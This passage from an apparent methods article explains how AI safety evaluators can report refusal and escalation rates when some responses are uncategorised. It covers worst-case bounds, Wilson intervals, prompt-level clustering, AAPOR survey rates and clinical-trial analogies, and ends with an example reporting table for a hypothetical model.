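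That label is doubtful, because a chi-squared test can't show what the missing answers would have been. Many of the unreadable responses from Qwen and Opus were hedged, with openings like "This depends on". Models presumably hedge more on items they are unsure about, and earlier answers had about twice as much effect on those items. Leaving out hedged responses could therefore make the effect look smaller than it is.

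Temkit then filled in every unreadable answer under two extreme assumptions. The main effect size was d = −0.17, where d is the average shift divided by its standard deviation and the sign gives the direction. It shrank to −0.025 when every unreadable answer was filled in to weaken the effect, and grew to −0.32 when every one was filled in to strengthen it.

Temkit considers both extremes implausible and concludes that the direction is robust but the exact size is not. This is mostly fair, although the direction is less certain than it appears from the two figures. The 95% interval around the headline result, which allows for repeated use of the same items, extends 0.04 on either side, and an interval of similar width around −0.025 would include zero. The result is vulnerable because the average shift was only about five percentage points, while 7% of the answers were missing.

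### Sampling error

The bounds so far describe the 200 responses that the evaluator collected. If those responses are a sample of what the model does with prompts of this kind, sampling adds more uncertainty. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a guide to testing models that screen research literature, points out that sampling error is meaningless when the results cover the entire population of interest. Safety evaluators usually want to know how the model will behave with other prompts, so they need to report sampling error.

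For a simple percentage, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With an observed rate p from n independent responses, the 95% interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

For model A's 30 escalations in 200 responses, the Wilson interval is 10.7% to 20.6%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same result here but fails for rare categories. If a model escalated in none of 50 responses, the familiar formula would give 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would be 0% to 7.1%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the familiar formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items.

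The width of the interval depends heavily on the denominator. Hu and colleagues found a severity escalation rate of 3.20% in 1,250 pairs, which has a Wilson interval of 2.36% to 4.33%. They also found that 80% of the escalations began with a safe prompt, but that figure has a much wider interval, from 65% to 90%, because it is based on only 40 cases.

With ten times as many responses and the same percentages, model A's Wilson interval would narrow to between 13.5% and 16.6%, but its worst-case bounds would still be 15% and 30%. A large evaluation can therefore look very precise and still leave most of the uncertainty unreported.

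A cautious way to combine the two is to take the lower end of the Wilson interval for the lower bound and the upper end for the upper bound. For model A, that gives 10.7% to 36.7%. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests how well models predict real people's answers, published ranges of both kinds for 270 comparisons. When it allowed only for missing answers, 256 of the ranges excluded zero. When it also allowed for the choice of participants, only 102 did, so sampling error was evidently the bigger problem in that study.

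### Repeated attempts at the same prompt

The Wilson interval assumes that responses are independent, but repeated attempts at the same prompt are not. If a model escalates on the first attempt at a prompt about self-harm, it will probably do so on the next nine. Those ten responses contain much less information than responses to ten different prompts.

The loss depends on the number of attempts per prompt, m, and on the intraclass correlation, ρ, which measures how alike the responses to one prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different prompts and 1 if they are always the same. The design effect, the factor by which the variance grows, is

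1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

If model A's 200 responses came from 20 prompts with ten attempts each, and ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5. The 200 responses would then provide only as much information as about 36 independent ones, and the interval for the 15% escalation rate would widen from 10.7–20.6% to about 7–30%.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested ordinary 95% intervals on maths problems built from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. When they came from 10 templates with ten variants each, the intervals were about as wide but contained it only 51% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same prompt can make intervals unreliable in the same way as variants of the same template.

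One solution is a bootstrap clustered by prompt. The evaluator repeatedly draws prompts at random, with replacement, takes all the responses to each one, and recalculates the rate. The middle 95% of these rates form the 95% interval. Hu and colleagues do this for a test in which six models answered the same 600 prompts.

The cluster may also need to be larger than a single prompt. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether agents break EU law, has 600 requests adapted from 60 originals. It averages ten attempts at each request, then clusters the 600 averages by original request.

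Clustered intervals work poorly with few prompts. In Qiu's test with 10 templates, intervals from a bootstrap by template contained the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals using an estimate of ρ from earlier data raised this to 93–98%. Evaluators who can choose should therefore use more prompts and fewer attempts at each.

### What surveys and clinical trials do

Survey researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. AAPOR sorts every person or household in a sample into one of four groups: interviews, eligible cases without an interview, cases of unknown eligibility, and ineligible cases. It then defines six response rates and three refusal rates. The refusal rates all have the same numerator and differ only in how they treat unknown cases. Applied to model A's 60 refusals, with uncategorised responses as the unknown cases, they would be:

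| AAPOR rate | Treatment of unknown cases | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal Rate 1 | Keep them all in the denominator | 60/200 = 30.0% |
| Refusal Rate 2 | Keep an estimated share, e, in the denominator (here 60%) | 60/188 = 31.9% |
| Refusal Rate 3 | Leave them all out | 60/170 = 35.3% |

AAPOR's reporting rules suit model evaluations well. They require researchers to name the exact rate they used, explain how they estimated e, and prepare a table that accounts for every case. They also forbid choosing e to make the response rate look better.

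The AAPOR formulas fit model evaluations less well. In a survey, a household of unknown eligibility has given neither an interview nor a recorded refusal, so it can affect only the denominator. An uncategorised response from a model may itself be a refusal, which would change the numerator. Model A's true refusal rate could therefore be as high as 45%, well above the highest of the three AAPOR rates.

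Refusals also mean something different in surveys. If someone first refuses an interview and later agrees, AAPOR counts the case as an interview. In a safety evaluation the refusal is itself a result, so repeating a prompt until the model answers would discard the refusals the evaluator wanted to measure.

A categorised-only rate resembles a completers-only analysis in a clinical trial, which includes only the people who finished treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis includes everyone in their assigned group, even if they stopped taking the drug. Suppose 100 people start a drug, 60 finish and 45 of those recover. The recovery rate is 75% among completers but 45% among everyone who started, if nobody who dropped out recovered. Categorised-only and completers-only rates can both mislead because the excluded cases may differ from the included ones. In a trial, for example, people who drop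 out may be doing worse than those who stay.

Intention-to-treat analysis determines who belongs in the denominator, but it doesn't fill in missing outcomes. Depending on those outcomes, the recovery rate in the example could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. Manski thinks it is rarely credible to assume that such outcomes are missing at random.

Intention-to-treat analysis is mainly meant to preserve the balance that random assignment creates between groups, but a single model's escalation rate involves no such groups. A comparison of two models on the same prompts does become unbalanced if the evaluator drops different prompts for each model. Missing outcomes also differ, because a patient who leaves a trial still recovers or doesn't, whereas gibberish from a model has no hidden outcome. If a judge fails to label a readable response, the evaluator can read it.

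### A reporting table

The tables below show a full report for model A, assuming one response to each of 200 different prompts, half plain and half jailbreaks. The worst-case bounds describe these 200 responses, and the Wilson intervals show the sampling error in the all-response rates.

| Outcome category | Count | Share of all 200 | Share of 170 categorised | Worst-case bounds | 95% Wilson interval |
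|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied | 80 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 40.0–55.0% | 33.5–46.9% |
| Explained refusal | 40 | 20.0% | 23.5% | 20.0–35.0% | 15.0–26.1% |
| Silent refusal | 20 | 10.0% | 11.8% | 10.0–25.0% | 6.6–14.9% |
| Escalated | 30 | 15.0% | 17.6% | 15.0–30.0% | 10.7–20.6% |
| Uncategorised | 30 | 15.0% | Not applicable | Not applicable | 10.7–20.6% |

The second table records the rules behind the counts. The tie and retry rules are examples of choices an evaluator could make before collecting responses.

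| Item | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Overlap rule | A response that both refuses and escalates counts as escalated. This applies to 18 of the 30 escalated responses. |
| Tie rule | The majority label of three judges wins. If all three differ, a person who doesn't know which model responded decides. |
| Retry rule | The evaluator repeats a call once if an error message shows a connection failure, and never repeats a call because the output was empty. |
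| Causes of uncategorised responses | The judges declined to label 18 readable responses, and 12 were gibberish. |
| Uncategorised share by model and condition | Model A: 8% of plain prompts, 22% of jailbreaks, 15% overall. Model B: 27%, 33% and 30%. |
| Follow-up sample | A person read a random 15 of the 30 uncategorised responses and found 3 escalations. The estimated escalation rate is 18.0% (95% interval 16.5–21.0%). |
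| Labelling errors | For escalation, the judges' combined label has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. None of the figures in these tables correct for this. |

A one-sentence summary could say, "Model A escalated in at least 15% of 200 responses, and in up to 30% if every response we could not categorise was also an escalation."
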